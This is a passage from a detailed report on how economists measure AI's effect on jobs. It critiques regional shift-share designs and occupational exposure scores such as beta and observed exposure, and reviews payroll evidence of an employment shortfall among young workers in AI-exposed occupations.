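A regional AI score copies the structure of the robot measure but uses occupations in place of industries:

regional scoreᵢ = Σₒ (Lᵢₒ ÷ Lᵢ) × scoreₒ

Lᵢₒ ÷ Lᵢ is the share of the region's workers in occupation *o*, and scoreₒ is that occupation's exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or is doing. Suppose office workers score 0.5 and everyone else scores 0.1. A town where 30 per cent of workers have office jobs scores 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.22, while a town where 10 per cent do scores 0.14.

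In this example the regional score equals 0.1 plus 0.4 times the office share, so it varies between regions only because the office share does. Now suppose that higher interest rates eliminate 5 per cent of office jobs and AI eliminates none. The first town loses 1.5 per cent of its jobs and the second 0.5 per cent. In a regression on the AI score, this gap of one percentage point would appear to be an effect of AI. The result would be the same if AI had eliminated the jobs and interest rates had had no effect.

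The argument from shares fails because it requires that, without generative AI, office-heavy towns and other towns would have followed the same path after 2022. Rising interest rates and the other rival explanations for falling office employment could also have hit office-heavy towns harder. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) identifies the link between AI exposure and sensitivity to the wider economy as a central concern in the research. Checking for pre-trends helps less than usual because the Federal Reserve began raising rates only eight months before ChatGPT came out. The two groups of towns could have moved together throughout the 2010s and still diverged in 2022 because of interest rates.

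The argument from shifts fails because AI provides hardly more than one shift. Chinese imports grew at different rates in hundreds of industries and over two periods, whereas generative AI has a single starting date everywhere, November 2022. A researcher could instead treat the scores of hundreds of occupations as the shifts, but these scores are far from random. They are high for desk jobs and low for manual ones, and desk jobs have much else in common. In the two-town example, office workers average 20 per cent of employment and everyone else 80, so the effective number of shifts is 1 ÷ (0.04 + 0.64), or about 1.5. A finer list of occupations would raise this number, but if office occupations' scores move together, much of the increase would not come from independent shifts.

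AI does meet the condition that shares add up to one, because every worker has an occupation and every occupation has a score.

Foreign data cannot solve this problem either. Generative AI became available in most rich countries at about the same time, so no group of them was years ahead of the United States, as five European countries had been with robots. European central banks also raised interest rates in 2022, so a measure based on AI use by office workers in Sweden would mix the effects of AI and interest rates, just as the American one does.

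The problem of too-small error margins would be at least as bad as in the import study. Two cities with many insurance clerks share every shock to insurance offices, whether or not AI causes it, so treating them as independent evidence would make chance patterns look like effects.

### AI exposure is spread more evenly than import exposure

Even with a valid instrument, a regional comparison would rely on small differences in AI exposure. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, finds that the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next forty had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average.

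Suppose each shock reduced employment in proportion to a zone's exposure, by one percentage point in the average zone. The ten zones hit hardest by imports would lose 5.8 points, 4.8 more than the average. The ten most exposed to AI would lose 1.2 points, only 0.2 more than the average. Ordinary local differences could easily hide a gap that small. Most of the job losses from AI would be common to every zone, so they would fall in the missing intercept, which comparisons between zones can't measure.

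The workers differ as well. EIG defines the import-hit group as the 5 per cent of workers, about 6 million people, in industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15 per cent of the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. All were in manufacturing. It measures AI exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could complete in half the time or less. Nobody knows what share puts a job at risk, so EIG tried several thresholds.

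| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High school or less | a majority | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | about a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the top ten zones, relative to the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

The group is smaller and better-off at higher thresholds. Fewer than 1 per cent of workers are in occupations where AI could speed up 90 per cent of tasks this much, and nearly two-thirds of them are in the top third of earners. Americans have become more educated since the early 1990s, but the groups still differ when EIG compares each with the workforce of its own time.

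EIG concludes that AI is likely to do less lasting harm than Chinese imports did. Over 16 years, low-paid workers in the industries most exposed to China lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing. Educated workers also fared better after the Great Recession and the decline of coal mining. The Federal Reserve can offset scattered job losses by supporting demand across the country, but it cannot direct that support to a single town.

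This is good evidence about shocks that did not affect most white-collar work. Well-paid workers escaped import competition by moving to firms and industries that did not compete with China. A displaced financial analyst would mostly find vacancies in other office jobs, which may be just as exposed to AI. EIG also acknowledges that AI could displace far more people than imports did, and do so faster, because installing software takes less time than building a rival factory. It considers this unlikely, partly because the data centres it would require take years to build, but adds that if it did happen, comparisons with past shocks would be pointless.

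### Regional studies of AI so far

Some researchers have built regional AI measures anyway. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, propose separate shift-share measures for routine automation, which they expect to fall mainly on rural areas, and for AI, which they expect to fall mainly on cities. Separating the two makes sense because a single "technology" score would average a shock to factories with a shock to offices. But the paper's 120 regions are an illustrative calibration, so its estimates demonstrate the method and don't measure effects on real employment. Its instrument also relies on regional occupation shares being exogenous, which is hard to defend for occupations as broad as office work.

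Tran and colleagues also cite a study of US commuting zones from 2010 to 2021 that linked AI exposure to a steeper fall in the share of people in work. Its data end before ChatGPT, so it concerns older kinds of AI. Comparisons of industries after 2022 also give mixed results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* summarises work by Johnston and Makridis (2025), who found that employment and total pay rose on average in the more exposed sectors but fell where AI directly replaces workers.

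*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) projects how exposed workers in five US metropolitan areas will be to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The five areas together have about 11 per cent of non-farm jobs. The results are forecasts and do not measure job losses, but they show another weakness of regional comparisons. The model assumes that firms around San Francisco adopt AI soonest, but many people there work remotely for employers elsewhere. Accounting for them lowers the projected 2027 exposure of the area's financial workers by 16.8 per cent and of its legal workers by 15.7 per cent. Chinese imports competed with the local factories where people worked, whereas a remote worker's exposure to AI depends partly on decisions made in another city, which further reduces the differences between regions.

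### What could serve instead

Random variation in AI exposure would give the best estimates. The guide by Borusyak and colleagues describes a public-works programme in Addis Ababa that Franklin and his co-authors studied in 2023. The programme offered jobs first in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, but its effects spread across the city because people commute. The researchers used commuting patterns to calculate how exposed each local labour market was to the programme, and found that private wages rose substantially. A state government could similarly give AI tools to its county offices in random order. That would yield a clean estimate of the tools' effects in public offices, though it might not apply to private firms, which can cut staff more easily.

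Another possibility is a share specific to AI, as the Cuban share was to Cuban migration. If one supplier of office software added AI features a year before its rivals, regions whose employers already used that supplier would have received AI earlier than regions with as many office workers but a different supplier. Both groups would do the same amount of office work, so interest rates would affect them alike. The comparison would still fail if the two suppliers' customers differed in other ways, for instance if one supplier mainly served large firms. One study of older AI applied the same logic, using firms' hiring links with particular universities as an instrument for adoption.

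The exposure score can also change over time. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) updates its occupational scores with each generation of AI, from chatbots to reasoning models and agents, and compares occupations with similar workforces whose exposure rose by different amounts. If chatbots mainly affected copywriters in 2023 and agents mainly affected software testers in 2025, employment trends in the two occupations should change at different times. The 2022 rise in interest rates could not easily produce that difference in timing.

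This approach gives researchers only a few dates instead of one, and the data cover only two quarters of the agent era. The comparison group can also mislead, because part of the estimated gap comes from young people's employment holding up in health care and other in-person services, where exposure barely changed. The scores also measure what AI could do in an occupation, which may differ from what employers use it for.

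## How occupations are scored for exposure to AI

Economists studying the China shock could look up how many dollars' worth of Chinese furniture or toys entered the United States each year. There is no comparable record of the work AI does for employers, so researchers rely on exposure scores for occupations. Any flaw in a score carries over into the comparisons that use it.

The most widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which the journal *Science* published in 2024. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

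### From a task list to a number

The score starts from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks of each occupation. The 2023 study used 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, would at least halve the time a person needs without making the result worse. They chose among three labels:

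- E0: the model would not halve the time, or the result would be worse.
- E1: the model alone, used through a chat window, would halve the time.
- E2: the model alone would not, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

An E1 task counts as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. The half value reflects the extra investment that the software would need. The occupation's score, called beta, is the weighted average over its tasks:

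β = Σₜ wₜ × rₜ

Here rₜ is the value of task *t* and wₜ is its weight. O*NET divides tasks into core and supplemental. Core tasks get twice the weight of supplemental tasks, and the weights add up to one. The table shows the calculation for an insurance claims clerk, using invented tasks and ratings.

| Task | Weight | Label | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise incoming claims (core) | 0.2 | E1 | 1 | 0.20 |
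| Write to customers about decisions (core) | 0.2 | E1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Check claims against policy records (core) | 0.2 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Interview customers about the damage (core) | 0.2 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order office supplies (supplemental) | 0.1 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Inspect damaged property (supplemental) | 0.1 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| β | | | | 0.55 |

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure to cover both AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, and they do not predict when firms will adopt it. The clerk's beta of 0.55 therefore does not mean that AI will do 55 per cent of the work, or that 55 per cent of clerks will lose their jobs.

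An occupation's score depends heavily on how E2 tasks are counted. The clerk would score 0.40 if they counted for nothing and 0.70 if they counted in full. About 19 per cent of American workers are in occupations with a beta of at least 0.5. Based on the human ratings, 3 per cent of workers are in occupations that score above half if software still to be built is left out, and up to 49 per cent if it is counted fully.

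Humans and an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's own model, each labelled the tasks. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, few of whom knew the occupations firsthand. Humans and GPT-4 gave the same beta value to 65.6 per cent of tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. They agreed on 80.8 per cent of tasks about whether the label should be E1, but the correlation was only 0.22. Humans labelled about 15 per cent of tasks E1 and GPT-4 labelled 14 per cent, so random labelling in those proportions would produce agreement about 75 per cent of the time, mostly on tasks that neither labelled E1. Occupation averages match more closely because some errors on individual tasks cancel out.

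### Scores from abilities and from usage records

An older score, which the academics Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, is based on human abilities instead of tasks. They asked online workers how closely each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, related to each of 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension. An occupation scores highly if it relies heavily on abilities that relate to many of the applications. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) uses this score alongside beta and cautions that the two do not cover the same technology, even on a common scale. The older score also covers AI that plays games and recognises pictures, whereas beta covers language models and software built on them.

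The two scores may still share a deeper flaw. Rai concludes in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that both largely relabel how much thinking, as opposed to manual work, an occupation involves. If so, comparing occupations by either score is close to comparing desk jobs with other jobs, and the results are open to the same rival explanations as those based on the regional scores.

The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use Claude rather than what AI could do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, matches anonymised conversations to O*NET tasks and reports each occupation's share of them. A conversation reveals the task but not the user's job, and students and hobbyists also do tasks such as editing text. In OpenAI's records, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations match the task of editing written material,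 although only 1.6 per cent of workers are in occupations that list it.

### Observed exposure: could do, and does

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines the two approaches in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and Claude's records also contain enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use, in which software sends the work to Claude and takes back the result, gets full weight, while use in which Claude assists a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each one takes.

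Suppose the claims clerk spends 30 per cent of the day summarising claims and 20 per cent writing to customers. Insurers have automated the summaries, clerks use Claude to help draft the letters, and the records contain little use of Claude for other tasks. Observed exposure is then 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.40, compared with a beta of 0.55.

Language models could speed up 94 per cent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure is 33 per cent. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills, a pharmacy task, as fully exposed, but the Anthropic report records no use of Claude for it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can hold back use. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent, and data-entry keyers reach 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks,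 bartenders and lifeguards, score zero.

This measure tracks displacement better than beta, because AI cannot yet have displaced anyone by doing a task that nobody gives it. The half weight for assisting use is an assumption, though. If a clerk drafts letters twice as fast with AI's help, the insurer may need fewer clerks, just as it would with automation. The measure also uses the 2023 labels, so a task rated E0 that year scores zero however much people now use Claude for it. Such tasks make up only 3 per cent of Claude use, so the measure has missed little use so far.

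Anthropic tested the measure against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, but has no such relationship with beta alone. This is mild support at best, since the test compares a score with a forecast, and Anthropic notes that the government's past forecasts added little to a simple extrapolation of existing trends. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between beta and observed exposure across 756 occupations. This is not independent evidence of how widely workers use AI, because observed exposure is partly calculated from beta, a problem that *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* notes with such hybrid scores.

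AI developers produced most of the leading scores, and only Felten's index came from outside the industry. OpenAI staff led the work on beta, Anthropic publishes the usage shares and observed exposure, and Microsoft researchers built a similar score from conversations with its Copilot assistant. This reliance on developers is hard to avoid because they hold the usage records. They benefit if their products look capable but suffer if the public blames them for unemployment, so the direction of any bias is difficult to guess. Outside researchers have mostly tested whether the scores stay stable when one input changes.

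### Changing the model that does the rating

If beta measures a property of occupations, competent raters should assign similar labels. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same instructions and task descriptions to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Agreement between raters fell as low as 57 per cent, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern University, where Yin works, reports the range as 14 to 51 per cent of the average job's tasks in *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3 to 51 per cent.

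Some of the spread between GPT-4 and the later models may reflect progress in what models can do. But Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 both came out in 2025, so progress cannot explain why Claude rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini rated them much lower.

The choice of rater also affected estimates of job losses. In one comparison of individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold. In a comparison of counties, a significant negative effect became an insignificant positive one. Yin's opinion article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes the second result as predicting employment gains. The paper supports only the weaker claim that changing the rater turned an estimated job loss into a null result.

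The share of jobs above a cut-off is especially sensitive to the choice of rater. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) scored British jobs with a range of language models. Average exposure varied moderately, from 0.29 to 0.46, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent. If one rater changes the label for checking policy records from E2 to E0, for example, the claims clerk's beta falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the clerk drops out of the "more than half exposed" group. When many occupations score close to the cut-off, small disagreements between raters move millions of workers across it. The British study therefore uses only each job's position in the ranking.

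Exposure rankings are steadier than exposure levels, partly because it is easy to separate physical jobs from office jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether an AI could learn them through trial and error with feedback. Its occupation scores have a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with beta, depending on which of three models does the rating. Leaving out tasks that need physical work lowers the correlation to between 0.38 and 0.43. The two scores measure different things, so they need not match closely, but most of their overall agreement comes from both rating jobs like roofing as less exposed than jobs like accounting. It is much harder to determine which office workers are more exposed than others, and Yin has said that the models' rankings of the jobs most at risk barely correlate.

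### Changing the platform that supplies the records

Usage data avoid the problem of a model rating itself but depend on who uses the platform. Yin and Ogut compared ten scores built from Claude and Copilot records, applying the same statistical method to the same data on American workers from 2015 to 2024. The largest estimated effect on employment after 2022 was 1.9 times the smallest. Replacing records of ordinary Claude users with those of business customers, whose software connects directly to the same models, reversed the sign of the estimated effect, although the positive estimates were not statistically significant.

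They trace the differences to each platform's customers and measure the imbalance with a simple ratio:

representation = occupation's share of conversations ÷ its share of employment

Computer and mathematical workers account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 3.4 per cent of US employment, a ratio of about 9. Among business customers, their share is 52 per cent and the ratio is about 15. Food preparation workers account for 0.7 per cent of conversations and 8.8 per cent of employment, a ratio of 0.08. The mix of use also changes as products change. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, 42 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

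Dividing each score by this ratio adjusts it to match the workforce. Statistical assistants then fall 340 places in the ranking, while customer service representatives rise 145 and office clerks 132. The employment effect that Yin and Ogut estimate with observed exposure shrinks by 93 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. With Copilot data, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the effect shrinks by 42 per cent and remains significant. The link between observed exposure and the government's growth projections weakens by 45 per cent.

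The correction may go too far. Programmers probably appear so often in Claude's records partly because Claude is good at programming, and dividing by the ratio removes that information along with the distortion. A survey supports this, since workers in over-represented occupations also report using AI at work more often. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range. That seems right, but for employment the range runs from almost no effect to the full original effect.

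### Scores from 2023 in the policy of 2026

Researchers have proposed many improvements, but policy work still relies largely on the original ratings. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), from the research arm of Cohere, another AI developer, describes this as a gap between researchers and policymakers. The International Monetary Fund and the OECD have cited the 2023 figures, and proposals in the US Senate have referred to them (Cohere, 2026).

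Ratings from early 2023, like the 1970 industry mix in the robot study, cannot reflect what the technology did later. That makes them useful to a researcher comparing employment before and after, but a poor guide to who is exposed now. Developers have since built much of the software that was hypothetical when the E2 label was defined, so a task that scored half a point in 2023 may deserve a full point today. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores quickly lose validity and that their makers should recheck them periodically against outside evidence.

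Another remedy is to combine scores. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank and co-authors, who found that individual scores are only weakly correlated and sometimes point in opposite directions. No single score predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five established approaches explained 29.8 per cent of the variation between occupations.

### The jobs that were supposed to move abroad

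Economists scored occupations for their potential to be offshored before they scored them for exposure to AI. In the 2000s, many Americans feared that the internet would send office work to India and China. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2007) rated 817 occupations by whether the work had to happen at a particular place in the United States and whether it needed face-to-face contact. Data entry and computer programming received the highest score, 100. Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs were or would become potentially offshorable within a decade or two.

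Ten years later, those jobs had not disappeared. Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) matched Blinder's scores with Census Bureau data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between a job's score and its later growth. *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), a Marginal Revolution blog post quoting the New York Times, reports that 15 of 26 "highly offshorable" occupations had grown and 11 had shrunk. Altogether they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. Data-entry work declined, but the number of actuaries rose.

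The occupations that Blinder rated highly did see the largest increase in people working from home, so firms used the new technology to spread the work around the United States instead of sending it overseas. Ozimek worked at the time for Upwork, a marketplace for remote freelancers that stood to gain from this conclusion, but he used government employment figures. The same occupations might have grown faster without offshoring, so his result doesn't show that offshoring caused no job losses. It does show that knowing which jobs could be moved overseas didn't help predict which would shrink.

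Beta is closer to Blinder's score than to the import measure in *The China Syndrome*, which was based on goods that had actually arrived. Observed exposure falls between these two kinds of measure because it tracks real use of AI but doesn't measure whether employers cut staff as a result.

### Ranking occupations without forecasting losses

Defenders of exposure scores reply that critics are testing the scores against claims the scores' creators never made. Blinder said in 2007 that his scale only ranked occupations, that its numbers were not probabilities, and that far fewer jobs would move offshore than could. Eloundou and colleagues made a similar disclaimer. On this view, researchers should use a score to divide workers into more and less exposed groups, then use employment data to see whether the groups diverge. Even Yin wants to keep the scores, provided that researchers publish a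 range instead of one number. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the American think tank Equitable Growth, also describes them as useful approximations while better data are lacking.

The reply works well as an answer to people who read "19 per cent of workers" as a forecast. It also fits Ozimek's study, which used Blinder's ranking as the defenders recommend and produced a useful result even though it found no gap. The reply is weaker where the ranking changes with the rater or the platform, as it does among office workers. Researchers can address this by repeating the comparison with several scores and trusting only findings that hold across all of them.

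When a government allocates money by a single ranking, the choice of ranking can change who receives it. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund, first with the ranking from platform records and then with the version that matches the workforce. Under the first ranking, 39 per cent of the money went to occupations that did not count as exposed under the second, mostly well-paid ones with many graduates.

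## Payroll records: the employment gap for young workers

Defenders of exposure scores recommend using them only to sort workers into groups, then checking employment records for differences between the groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, do this with payroll records that are only weeks old. They first released the paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data through June 2026. The title compares young office workers to the canaries that miners once used to detect gas.

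### The payroll sample

The records come from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. The economists kept only full-time workers under 70 at firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Using the same firms throughout keeps changes in ADP's client list from looking like hiring or firing.

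Sample size matters because the groups being studied are small. In a typical month the Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, so estimates of the group's total size often jump by 20 per cent or more from one month to the next.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ranked occupations by beta, using GPT-4's ratings of tasks, and divided them into five groups. The least exposed group includes cleaners, home health aides and warehouse labourers, and the most exposed includes software developers and customer service representatives. The groups have about the same number of occupations but different numbers of workers. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a public series built from similar ADP records, the least exposed fifth of occupations had 6.4 per cent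 of the sample's jobs in November 2022 and the most exposed fifth had 38.3 per cent.

### Where the 19 per cent comes from

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the sample as a whole and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The economists conclude that there is no sign of widespread job loss from AI.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in 2022, the exposed occupations now have 89 and the less exposed ones have 110. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have 110 too:

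shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

The 19 per cent is therefore a relative effect. Actual employment of young workers in the exposed occupations fell by 11 per cent. Those occupations employed about 57 per cent of the young workers in 2022, so their decline lowered the total by roughly 6 percentage points. Growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points, and young people's employment in the sample fell by 1.9 per cent overall.

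The calculation assumes that, without AI, employment in the exposed occupations would have grown as fast as in the others. That assumption fails if some young people took jobs in care or warehouses because they could not find office work, since their move would lower employment in the exposed occupations and raise it in the others. If employment in the less exposed occupations would have grown by 5 per cent without this shift, the shortfall would be 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.05), or 15 per cent.

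Older workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent, similar to growth in less exposed occupations. This comparison strengthens the study, because anything that hurt exposed occupations in general should have hurt their older workers too.

### Why the headline measure changed

Earlier versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) led with a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a company cut all its young staff by 10 per cent, whatever their occupation, the regression attributed the cut to the company's own circumstances. The first version reported a relative decline of 13 per cent in young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs, and the November version raised the figure to 16 per cent.

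By the simpler method, the employment shortfall for young workers widened by 4 points, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The 13 and 16 per cent figures use a different method, so comparing 13 with 19 per cent would overstate the increase as 6 points.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they now prefer the simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices. The regression had also become less stable. When they reran it with the August 2025 settings, after improving the matching of job titles to occupations and filling in missing titles, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed group shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points, a unit close to per cent for small changes. Chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in four. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at 12.8 log points. With looser rules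 about which firms to include, both groups show statistically significant declines, of 6.8 and 11.3 log points. All of these estimates are well below the raw shortfall of 19 per cent, which suggests that part of it comes from exposed young people working at firms that grew more slowly.

The simpler figure also depends on how the economists handled missing job titles. About 30 per cent of workers in the data have no job title, so the economists filled the gaps from each worker's earlier or later records. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 12 per cent with this step and by 8 per cent without it.

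### Fewer hires, not more exits

The economists count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. Since 2022 both rates have fallen for all ages. Among young workers, hiring fell more in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. Separations fell at least as much in the highly exposed occupations, whereas displacement would have pushed them up.

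Employment of young workers can fall even if they leave their jobs at the usual rate. Suppose employers have 100 clerks aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and another 25 leave, so employers need to hire 50 young clerks to keep the number steady. If they hire only 46, they end the year with 96, a fall of 4 per cent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates a similar decline, 3.8 per cent a year, for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

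The decline is also steepest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into those that automate a task and those in which the user and Claude collaborate on it. Young people's employment grew about 10 per cent less in occupations whose share of automating conversations was one standard deviation higher, a typical distance from the average. For workers over 50, the difference was under 1 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Collaborative use had no clear link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

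This is the best evidence in the paper that AI plays some part, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would spare occupations where people use AI collaboratively. But it relies on one company's usage records, and such results can change with the platform.

Base pay shows little difference between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with their employer, real pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no clear link with exposure. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and stock awards, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Employers are also often slow to cut salaries, even when they need fewer people.

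### The gap was already moving before ChatGPT

To look for a pre-trend, the economists used a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018 and compared young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Office work held up better than in-person work during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 employment in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment was back to about its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and roughly 17 points below that level by June 2026.

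The economists argue that if a pandemic boom were wearing off, the decline should have stopped at the old level. This is a reasonable argument that over-hiring isn't the whole explanation. But the speed of the decline does not fit neatly with an AI explanation. The 13-point loss between mid-2020 and November 2022 and the later 17-point loss over a little more than three and a half years both work out at about 5 points a year. On these rounded figures, the relative decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. AI could have taken over as the cause just as the pandemic effect ran out, but a single trend that began in 2020 would fit the totals equally well.

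The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. SIEPR finds it more plausible that AI's effect began in 2024, because AI models could do little in 2022 and few firms were using them.

### Education halves the estimate

In this longer-running sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 18 points less than in the least exposed fifth. When the economists controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9 points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 20 points less growth to about 1 point more. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the same control cut the estimate from 19 points to 6, which was no longer distinguishable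 from zero.

Which figure is better depends on why education matters. If school closures left recent graduates less prepared, or the market for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI, the control removes a distortion and 9 is closer to the truth. If AI is hurting graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect and 18 is closer.

These possibilities are hard to separate in the data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. This favours AI as the explanation, since weaker graduates cannot easily account for it. In occupations where more than 70 per cent have degrees, however, employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference.

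### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

To test whether the 2022 rise in interest rates explains the shortfall, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added an existing measure of each occupation's sensitivity to rates as a control. The estimate barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. Occupations that are more sensitive to rates tend to be less exposed to AI, as in construction. The shortfall also kept widening after rates had peaked.

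The control for interest rates is limited because it relies on their effects before 2020, which were strongest in industries that make goods. The 2022 rise may have had different effects, such as making it harder for software companies to raise money, which the control would miss.

The over-hiring explanation applies mostly to technology companies, which recruited heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. When the economists left out computer occupations, the estimate hardly changed, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller. These results are also evidence against the idea that the gap was caused by a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for firms. They do not rule out over-hiring of office staff in other industries. The return to the 2018–19 position by late 2022 is better evidence on that question.

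Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. New recruits learn less when their colleagues are at home, which may make employers prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explains the falling share of juniors among new hires in AI-exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ran the same regression on ADP records and got the opposite result. After controlling for remote work, they found that each standard deviation of AI exposure lowered the junior share by 1.5 percentage points in 2025 relative to 2019, while remote work had no negative effect.

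The two studies define juniors differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age, and they cover different firms. Neither dataset is clearly better. The ADP estimate is also noisy, since the same coefficient was already −0.6 in 2018, too early for generative AI to explain it. The economists' other evidence is more persuasive. Among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, those more exposed to AI also have slower growth in young people's employment.

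A general shortage of openings could hurt young office workers more than others even if AI had no effect. Many jobs exposed to AI require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later and need openings at that age. The economists reply that the same divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

### Jobs outside the sample

The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP payroll sample. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a confidence interval for the difference of −5.5 to +1.1. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, did not reconcile the two estimates.

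| Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25, 2022–24 (percentage points) | ADP sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors, full-time employees | −13.2 | −1.9 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

ADP's payroll records and the national survey agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where ADP has a third of its young workers and the survey about a fifth. They disagree completely on education, health and public administration, which ADP covers thinly. The Census Bureau changed its population weights in 2024, and counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the gap in the national survey, to about 4 or 5 points. That still leaves most of the difference between the two sources unexplained. The shortfall in white-collar services looks real, but 19 per cent is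 too high an estimate for the whole country.

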